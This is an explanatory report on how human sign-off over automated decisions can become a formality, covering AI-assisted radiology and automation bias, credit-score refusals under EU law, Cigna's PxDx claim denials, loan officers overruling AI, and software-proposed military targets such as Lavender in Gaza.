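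Readers did better on the healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The software's low suspicion scores may have helped. On one healthy woman's mammogram, the software outlined three areas but scored them only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on that scan without AI, and only two did with it.

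False marks from the AI mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers rated the same share as unremarkable with or without AI.

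Everyone in the Nottingham study read without AI first, which is a weakness in its design. If the readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is what happened on the misleading scans. But Taib and colleagues found that readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, and a general change of habit would probably have shown up on the other scans too. The sample was also small, the readers had little experience with AI, and the team had deliberately filled the set with the software's errors, so the size of the fall may be quite different in a clinic.

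Reading took little time in either case. With AI, median times rose from 25 seconds for scans with no marks to 34 seconds for scans with four or more. Readers were quickest where the software had marked nothing, which is also where a cancer it had missed would be.

### When the AI's opinion comes second

A radiologist can instead read the scan alone, record an opinion and only then see the AI's. A team led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested both orders. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. The first reading was unaided, the second was with AI, and the third was with AI and heatmaps of the areas that most influenced its output. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, without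 telling the radiologists.

| How radiologists responded to altered recommendations | With AI | With AI and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Followed one they had seen before deciding | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Gave up a correct first opinion after seeing one | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Forming an opinion first therefore gave the radiologists almost no extra protection. Experience helped somewhat. When the recommendation came first, without a heatmap, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered recommendations and the two most experienced followed 30%.

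Heatmaps did much better here than most research on explanations would predict. However, the radiologists always used them last, after reading the same scans twice. The heatmaps may also have revealed the planted errors, because the researchers altered the recommendation and a heatmap from the unaltered model would not have matched it. When software makes a real mistake, the same faulty analysis produces both the recommendation and the heatmap. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows which parts of a scan influenced the AI but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

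Other experiments with this order show that gains and losses can differ in size. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback (9.6 points among students). Changing an answer doesn't always mean deferring to the AI. Trainee radiologists in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* sometimes changed a rating because the AI's output made them notice something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than their own judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

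A radiologist who does a full reading before considering the AI's opinion saves no reading time. But if the system stores the radiologist's first opinion, the hospital can later see whether the AI changed it, which it can't tell from the signature on the final report.

### Why results can improve while the check gets weaker

Pesapane's radiologists also became more accurate on cases where his team had left the AI's recommendations unchanged, from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. Evidence from actual patients is even more favourable. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, used the score to assign it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

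*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram has appeared clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction due to AI, but the difference could be chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial established that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure and took far less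 of radiologists' time.

MASAI compared two complete ways of screening. It did not measure how often radiologists caught the cancers that the software missed, and the overall result can be good even if that catch rate is poor. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer, the AI marks 900 of the tumours, and radiologists find 85% of those 900 unaided and 95% with the marks. For the 100 cancers that the AI misses, the example uses the Nottingham rates of 71% and 39%.

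| Cancers | Found unaided | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 that the AI marks | 765 | 855 |
| 100 that the AI misses | 71 | 39 |
| All 1,000 | 836 | 894 |

Radiologists with AI find 58 more cancers overall, even though they catch 32 fewer of the 100 that the AI misses. Even if they caught none of those 100, they would still find 855 cancers with AI, compared with 836 without it. In this example, the AI would have to miss about 24% of all cancers before radiologists found fewer with it than without it. A hospital that tracks only its overall detection rate could therefore see that rate improve even if its radiologists stopped checking for cancers the AI missed.

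Neither the gain nor the loss is inevitable. American clinics widely adopted an older generation of mammogram-marking software, and insurers paid for it, but Pesapane recounts that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Conversely, people may be harder to mislead when they treat the AI as a colleague whose work they review. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave a second opinion after a first from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But overall accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms.

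### Signing a draft that the AI wrote

A radiologist working from an AI draft starts with a finished text and the images beside it. The best evidence from clinical practice comes from Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written earlier without them. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds.

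The radiologists edited the AI drafts heavily, typically making 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays. Colleagues who reviewed 800 of the reports, without knowing which had started as AI drafts, found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports with AI drafts and 16 of those without.

This is good evidence that the drafts did not make reports worse on average. It is weaker evidence of the catch rate, because some edits were probably stylistic and the researchers did not count the wrong statements that remained. Corrections also reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. If the radiologist and the AI both miss a fracture, nobody corrects the report until the patient comes back.

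Some of the drafts' errors were serious. During the study, the hospitals also tested a system that searched the drafts for unexpected cases of collapsed lung, without showing its alerts to doctors. It missed nine of the 33 cases that were serious enough for a radiologist to notify the patient's doctors. The radiologists described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain, but the AI's drafts said there was no significant collapse, so a radiologist who relied on those drafts would not have notified the patients' doctors.

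Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, came closer to measuring a catch rate. They planted one to three errors in half of a set of simulated draft reports for chest CT scans. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with a standard template to 435 with a draft, and the number of significant errors in the final reports did not clearly change. But only three people took part, two of them trainees, and they completed 30 reports from drafts, so the study was too small to rule out a substantial drop in vigilance.

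Radiologists may also become more willing to approve AI drafts as they get used to them. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a 2025 experiment in which five radiologists reviewed AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays. During the experiment, reading times fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts approved unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the radiologists learned which drafts they could trust or lowered their standards.

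AI drafts can now be nearly as accurate as the reports they replace. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found that 12.3% of AI-written reports and 11.0% of reports by other radiologists had errors they could fix by changing a sentence. A June 2026 ReachMD article, *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting*, gives a more cautious assessment. Reviewers judged 88.4% of AI reports acceptable, a similar share to the radiologists' own reports, but fewer of the AI reports were usable without revision. Most of the chest radiologists surveyed did not think the AI's reports were reliable enough to replace theirs. Even so, drafts this good would greatly weaken evidence like the second radiologist's review in the Reddy case.

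Rejecting a draft has disadvantages as well. The radiologist has to rewrite it, and many American radiologists earn more when they complete more reports. Wrongly overruling the AI may have even worse consequences for the radiologist, since mock-jury studies suggest that jurors judge a missed finding more harshly if the AI had flagged it.

American regulators are only beginning to deal with drafting tools. In June 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its "breakthrough" designation to two products that draft chest X-ray reports (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The designation speeds up a product's review but does not permit its sale. Harrison.ai announced another designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Aidoc, whose drafting tool also has the designation, intends radiologists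 to keep final approval, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*.

### Normal scans that no radiologist reads

European regulators have gone further by allowing software to report a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. The Berlin company Vara obtained a CE mark for this software in September 2026, certifying that it meets EU requirements. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls this the first such clearance anywhere, and gives Vara's estimate that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. At least one radiologist still reads every scan that the software does not classify as clearly normal.

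In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a CE mark for software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. British regulators at the time still required a radiologist to evaluate every decision by a similar product from behold.ai, according to The Verge Today.

A CE mark allows a company to sell its product for a stated purpose. National law and a screening programme's own rules decide who must read a scan, so the mark alone does not allow a programme to stop using human readers. In the United States, a federal rule requires a mammogram report to name an interpreting physician. Without one, the report would break that rule, and Medicare would have no physician's interpretation to pay for. An American clinic that wanted to use such software would therefore have a strong reason to find somebody to sign.

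That signature would add something only if the signer read the scan. Suppose the software clears 10,000 mammograms, five of which contain a visible cancer. A signer who approved the whole batch without opening an image would find none of the five. Reading every scan, at 25 seconds each, would take about 70 hours. A reader with the Nottingham catch rate of 39% would find two of the cancers, and one who did not know the AI's verdict, and caught 71%, would find three or four. Real readers would probably find fewer, because cancers were far more common in the Nottingham test than they would be among scans that software had cleared. That is few cancers for 70 hours of reading, though finding even one would matter a great deal to the woman who had it.

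AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* describes how Vara sets and monitors the threshold for clearing scans at each site, and tracks daily performance and changes in the mammography equipment. This monitoring could reveal a general decline that no single reader would notice, for example after a clinic replaces a scanner. Unlike a check of individual scans, it could not reveal that the software had missed a particular woman's cancer.

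A signature would also give the patient somebody to hold responsible. In a debate on chest X-rays covered by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, a radiologist named Hong pointed out that there was no legal framework for assigning responsibility when AI misses a finding. Having radiologists sign reports on scans they had not read would fill that gap by making them answerable for errors they had no chance to catch. Some of the scrutiny is now moving to institutions. On December 1, 2026, the American College of Radiology launched what Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) calls the world's first accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI.

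## Loans and insurance claims: one signature on many refusals

Radiologists sign reports one at a time, but a bank or health insurer can refuse thousands of people by the same rule, and a single employee may approve the refusals in bulk. Wrong refusals are also harder to find than missed cancers.

### From the credit score to the refusal letter

Someone who applies for a consumer loan gives the lender details such as name, address and income. The lender passes some of them to a credit agency, which finds the person's records and returns a score. The score is an estimate of how likely the person is to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. The lender compares the score with a cut-off and often runs its own checks too. If the score is too low, the lender's software may send a refusal letter automatically, or a clerk may confirm the refusal first.

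That clerk usually sees the score but not the data behind it. If the agency has confused the applicant with someone who left a phone bill unpaid, the result looks like any other low score. Refusing is also safer for the clerk, who may have to explain a loan to a low-scoring borrower who defaulted but will probably never hear about a good customer the bank turned away.

The SCHUFA judgment (*OQ v Land Hessen*, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal the factors it used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also maintained that it only supplied information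 and that its business partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the court there referred the question to the EU's court.

OQ's case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits solely automated decisions. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, so the Court had to decide whether a score can be a "decision" when a different company refuses the loan. It held that a score can be one if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden judges had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score that plays such a determining role already affects the applicant significantly, so producing it counts as a decision.

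Under a narrower reading, in which the score merely prepared the bank's decision, OQ would have had no effective right to an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it had not made the decision. The bank might have owed her one but could not have provided it, because lenders generally do not know how an agency arrives at a score. The bank could also have tried to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk confirm each refusal without assessing it. The Court closed this gap by placing the duties on the company that has the information. An agency may now produce a decisive score only if one of Article 22's exceptions applies, even if the applicant has not objected. The judges in Wiesbaden still had to determine whether German law provided a valid exception.

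A 2023 commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. A clerk's signature on each refusal would not have changed that finding unless clerks also regularly departed from the score, so that it no longer determined the outcome. The Court did not say how often they would need to depart from it. A high agreement rate would not prove that clerks had ignored the files, since the score might be accurate.

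### Enforcement in Austria and Hamburg

Austria's data protection authority applied this reasoning in September 2025, according to the blog datenschutz-notizen. A consumer had applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it about a minute later because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. After a complaint initiated by the privacy group noyb, the authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection and that KSV1870 had itself made an automated decision. None of the exceptions applied, because the agency had no contract with the consumer, no law authorised the decision and the consumer had not consented.

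The resulting ban only stops KSV1870 from using this complainant's data to calculate scores for automated decisions without the complainant's consent. The authority accepted that Unsere Wasserkraft's own automated screening was necessary for entering into a contract, so the supplier could go on refusing customers automatically. The authority reprimanded the supplier only for telling customers too little about the screening.

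On September 30, 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate replies to customers who asked why their credit card applications had been rejected. The company had rejected the applications without human intervention.

Neither case involved a clerk, so it is unclear how these authorities would treat a company whose staff confirm every refusal without looking. Under the SCHUFA judgment, such a clerk would not help the credit agency as long as the refusals kept matching the scores. The lender would still have to show that the clerk was meaningfully involved, or rely on an exception as Unsere Wasserkraft did.

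### American credit law: reasons but no human

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations do not require a person to make or approve an American lender's decision to refuse a loan. The lender must notify the applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examines the records of a financial technology platform that approves and prices unsecured personal loans with "no human intervention". The study's data include 125,345 applications to the platform from 2021 to 2023.

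The reason for a refusal can help an applicant more than a signature. Someone who learns that a lender refused them over an unpaid debt can check whether the debt is theirs. But software can produce vague or misleading reasons, and the applicant may be the only person who reads them closely. The Hamburg fine shows that a duty to explain decisions, like a duty to sign them, can become a formality.

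In many American states, a lender that wants to take a borrower's home must go to court and file an affidavit, a sworn statement by a person who has checked the borrower's records. During the wave of foreclosures after the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage companies produced these affidavits in bulk, a practice that became known as robo-signing. In 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, admitted under questioning by a Maine homeowner's lawyer that he signed thousands of foreclosure documents a month without verifying their contents. Press reports put the number at up to 10,000 a month, or about one a minute for someone working full-time.

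In 2012 the five biggest mortgage servicers reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. Most of the money was relief for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed. A year later a federal judge sentenced Lorraine Brown, who had run the document processing company DocX, to five years in prison. Her staff had signed other people's names on more than a million mortgage documents. No AI was involved, and many of the borrowers had in fact fallen behind on their payments. As in the Reddy case, the false claim was that someone had checked. Most homeowners never contested a foreclosure, so courts relied on the affidavits and hardly anyone had reason to question the person who had signed.

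### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

American health insurers often need a person to refuse a claim, because state laws and their own plans call for a doctor to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation based on internal documents and accounts from former executives, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were refusing claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

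Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for that procedure, the software pays the claim automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of Cigna's own doctors, known as medical directors, who can deny it along with hundreds or thousands of others in one batch.

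Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes their allegation that Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of review. ProPublica reported that one doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed.

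Cigna rejects this picture. According to its public account:

- PxDx is simple sorting technology, more than a decade old, that matches codes and uses no AI or algorithms.
- It covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, and applies after the patient has received treatment.
- The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews, and its denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.
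- Medical directors review the claims where the codes do not match and have no incentive to deny them. The savings go to the employers and other clients that fund the plans.
- A treating doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal. If the doctor is in Cigna's network, they should not bill the patient for the denied service.

Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to the value of the signature, because a doctor who opens no files adds no medical judgment either way. The simplicity of the rule is a better defence. If the plan covers a vitamin D test only for certain diagnoses and the bill gives a different one, a doctor looking only at the codes has nothing to decide. The patient's file might show a qualifying diagnosis that the clinic left off the bill, but only someone who opened the file would find it. Cigna in effect leaves that check to the treating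 doctor, who has to notice the denial and resubmit the claim.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the plaintiffs' estimate that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal denied claims. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to about 600 appeals. The plaintiffs argue that this gives Cigna reason to expect no consequences, while Cigna responds that they have pleaded no facts showing an unlawful scheme. The low appeal rate is weak evidence for either side, since it does not show that the denials were right, but patients who never receive a bill also have little reason to appeal.

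### What the ruling turned on

On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. The plaintiffs' health plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its medical directors were the ones using PxDx. Judges normally defer to an insurer's reasonable reading of a plan that gives it discretion. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Drozd found Cigna's reading unreasonable because it would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language.

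Some plaintiffs could therefore proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and with claims under California's unfair competition law. Judge Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he allowed them to try again. A judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Drozd did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had failed to review the insurance claims.

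So the doctors' signatures could be a formality even if every denial was correct. The plan promised that a doctor would make the determination, and the plaintiffs say they did not get that. If the plan had promised only that Cigna would compare codes against a published list, Cigna could have kept that promise with the same 1.2-second reviews.

The ruling also shows how hard it can be for a patient to discover who or what refused a claim. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not sue over PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had never processed their claims. One of its medical officers declared that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter listing the codes and the coverage policy, and that no such letters existed for these three. They had no evidence to the contrary. A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, received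 a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claims. He says he learned how Cigna was using the system only when he read ProPublica's article.

The case is set for trial on November 30, 2027. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12 removed another plaintiff, leaving Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh to represent everyone else if the court allows a class action. The two sides proposed that arguments over the class action run from October 29, 2026 to March 2027. By late August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Another class action over PxDx, *Snyder*, is ongoing in Connecticut, and the lawyers in both cases are questioning Cigna's witnesses together.

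### State laws that require a doctor

The outcome of the ERISA claim depended on the plan's wording, but the California plaintiffs also rely on a state statute. Under that statute, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues may deny care as medically unnecessary. The original version specified who had to decide but had much less detail about what that person had to look at, so an insurer could argue that a competent doctor's signature was enough.

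Newer laws go further. California's SB 1120, an amendment that took effect in 2025, bars AI tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. SB 815, a 2025 Texas law, prohibits an automated system from making such a denial even in part.

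A doctor who approved a thousand denials at once would struggle to satisfy the Arizona or California wording, because both describe a doctor working on an individual case. Proving a breach would still require evidence of what the doctor did, such as access logs or testimony. These laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because ERISA prevents states from regulating them. Such plans cover most Americans with insurance through work. For their members, a promise in the plan like the one in the Cigna case may be the only rule that requires a doctor to be involved.

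### Loan reviewers who improved on the software

Studies of real lending decisions are more encouraging about human review than the experiments on automation bias. In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu and colleagues, evaluators assessed loan applications together with an algorithm. They had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the gain varied across the four conditions.

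Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections. Evaluators did best when they overruled it because its stated reasons seemed inconsistent with one another or with the case. Seeing those reasons made their disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. The main benefit was fewer wrongful refusals, without a significant rise in loans that went bad.

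*1 + 1 > 2?*, another field experiment, by Lu and Zhang at a large Asian microloan company, supports the same conclusion. Evaluators improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Explanations helped more here than in most of the laboratory studies, perhaps because evaluators with a full file could check the explanations against it.

Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, studied a natural experiment at LendingClub, a large American platform for loans between individuals. The platform set interest rates by algorithm but also randomly selected some borrowers for verification by a person, even when their applications did not require it. Using data from 2007 to 2020, the researchers compared borrowers with identical credit profiles who differed only in whether a person had reviewed them. Reviewed borrowers ended up with significantly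 higher interest rates, and the increases predicted defaults better than the algorithm's rates alone.

A higher rate could also have caused defaults by making loans harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 funding shock at LendingClub to separate the two explanations, and concluded that reviewers had mostly identified riskier borrowers. They argue the reviewers interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. However, verification usually involved checking borrowers' income, so some reviewers may have learned facts the algorithm did not have. The researchers also think reviewers raised some rates out of caution, which would have protected the lender at the expense of borrowers who were no riskier than they looked.

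### Thirty minutes with the applicant

The most detailed study is of a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. AI made all the company's loan decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought people back, partly because a cap on interest rates made it harder to charge risky borrowers more. The AI now draws on more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns each application at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the colleague who handled the application. The officer then decides and must write down why.

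*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The officers often overruled the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. They also lent more on average than the AI advised (about 162,000 yuan against 127,000) and charged lower interest (14.5% against 18.2%).

The average loan earned an estimated 13,153 yuan under the officers' terms and 12,109 yuan under the AI's. The officers' changes raised profit as a share of the amount lent by an average of 0.209 percentage points. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the changes reduced profit on about 43% of loans.

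The average gain is less certain than it appears from these figures, because nobody could observe what would have happened under the AI's terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often and borrowed in proportion to the credit limit. Under these assumptions, larger loans look more profitable almost automatically, and the difference in loan size accounted for most of the officers' estimated contribution. Chen and colleagues say that errors in these estimates are unlikely to explain their other main result, about when officers did better or worse.

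| Circumstances of the loan | Change in the officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.37 |
| Officer approved it during the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| Officer asked for information the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer lagged behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 |
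| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

Officers helped most when they learned something the AI could not easily have known. One noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Officers did worst when the AI had an advantage, such as with borrowers who had several lenders, and when the officers had motives of their own. The company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind made less profitable decisions.

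The company changed those motives in July 2024, when it began giving equal weight to how many loans officers approved and how many of their recent loans defaulted. Afterwards, officers' knowledge of families and business prospects added more to profits, and their hometown ties did less harm. But fatigue and departures from the AI on complex cases became more costly. Making officers answer for results seems to have encouraged them to trust their own judgment, even when the AI's was better.

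The study measures the lender's profit, not fairness to applicants. It also leaves out applicants rejected by both the AI and the officer, because Chinese privacy law prohibits the company from keeping their records. Some of them may have been good borrowers, but neither the researchers nor the company can find out.

### What Cigna's doctors lacked

Cigna's medical directors and the Zhejiang loan officers had similar formal roles. Both could approve claims or loans that software had marked for refusal, and their companies issued the decisions on their authority. But their working conditions were very different.

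| | Cigna's doctors, according to the allegations | Loan officers in Zhejiang |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 1.2 seconds on average | A meeting of about 30 minutes |
| Information the software lacked | None, because they did not open the file | Answers from the applicant and a colleague |
| Reasons | A letter listing codes and a coverage policy | A written explanation by the officer |
| Feedback on mistakes | Rare appeals and resubmitted claims | Default rates, which counted towards their evaluation from July 2024 |

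The comparison is limited because the loan officers were predicting whether someone would repay, while the doctors were applying a coverage rule to a bill. A good conversation can improve a prediction, but it will not change which diagnoses a plan covers. Still, Cigna's doctors could have checked patients' medical records, which the software lacked, to see whether the diagnosis code was incomplete.

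At ten minutes per claim, reading those records for 300,000 denials would have taken 50,000 hours, the equivalent of about 150 doctors working full-time for two months. For a cheap test, such as one for vitamin D, the doctor's time might well cost more than paying the claim.

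## Military targeting: approving targets that software has proposed

An air strike cannot be reversed, so every useful check has to happen beforehand. In the United States and Israel, software now does much of the work that precedes those checks. Most of what outsiders know about the people who approve its results comes from anonymous sources and a few experiments.

### From data to strike

Armed forces choose some targets years in advance, from intelligence files and satellite images. They choose others within hours or minutes, when a vehicle or a person comes into view. The steps are broadly the same in both cases, and people approve something at each one.

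| Step | What software can contribute | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Flags and ranks buildings, vehicles or people | Putting something forward as a possible target |
| Identification | Compares it with databases and earlier images | The conclusion that it is a military target |
| Collateral damage estimate | Models the effects of different weapons | The forecast of harm to civilians and their property |
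| Legal review | Finds and summarises records | A military lawyer's advice on whether the attack would be lawful |
| Commander's order | Presents options for weapons and aircraft | The strike itself |

These five approvals are less independent than they look, because the last three depend on the identification. If the file lists a school as a barracks, the forecast of civilian deaths will be too low. A lawyer who relies on the same file will advise that the attack is lawful, and the commander will see a target that has passed every check.

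### What the law requires of the person who approves

The main rules are in a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If they doubt whether a school is in military use, they must presume that it is not. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. Customary law still binds them to most of the same rules, though governments disagree about some details.

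No rule sets a minimum time for the decision. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, and courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander could lawfully take 20 seconds to approve a target that analysts had verified thoroughly. Approving an unverified target in 20 seconds would breach the duty to verify if there was time to check it. The commander's order puts the attack into effect and identifies someone who decided on it, but it cannot make an unlawful attack lawful.

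The US Department of Defense has a separate rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Software that only recommends targets falls outside this definition, because an officer picks the target from the software's list and orders the strike.

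Human approval therefore takes the process outside the special rules for autonomy, however little the person did, much as it does under the GDPR's Article 22 when that article is read literally. The law of war still applies. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that the long debate about autonomous weapons has led regulators to overlook software that recommends targets.

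### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of nominal sign-off in war is *‘Lavender’*, by Yuval Abraham, a journalist in Jerusalem. The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published it on April 3, 2024. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, as Karner notes in *Habsora*. They had served in the war in Gaza and worked with AI systems that generated targets.

Lavender gave people in Gaza a percentage score for how likely they were to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. Abraham's sources said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or checking why the system had chosen someone. One source, quoted in Longreads (2024), described personnel as often only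 a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

The officers checked for men because the militant groups had no women in their armed wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. According to the sources, the army had earlier checked a sample of several hundred people by hand and found Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. Checking the target's sex could catch the women among them, but it would miss any man the system had confused with a militant of the same name, or who had acquired a militant's old phone.

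The sources also said that the army decided in advance how many civilians it would accept killing, up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant. If so, the collateral damage estimate would have involved little judgment, because an officer only had to compare a forecast with a fixed limit.

The Israeli military rejects this account and says that the software's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. In a statement to the Guardian, the military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and officers must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

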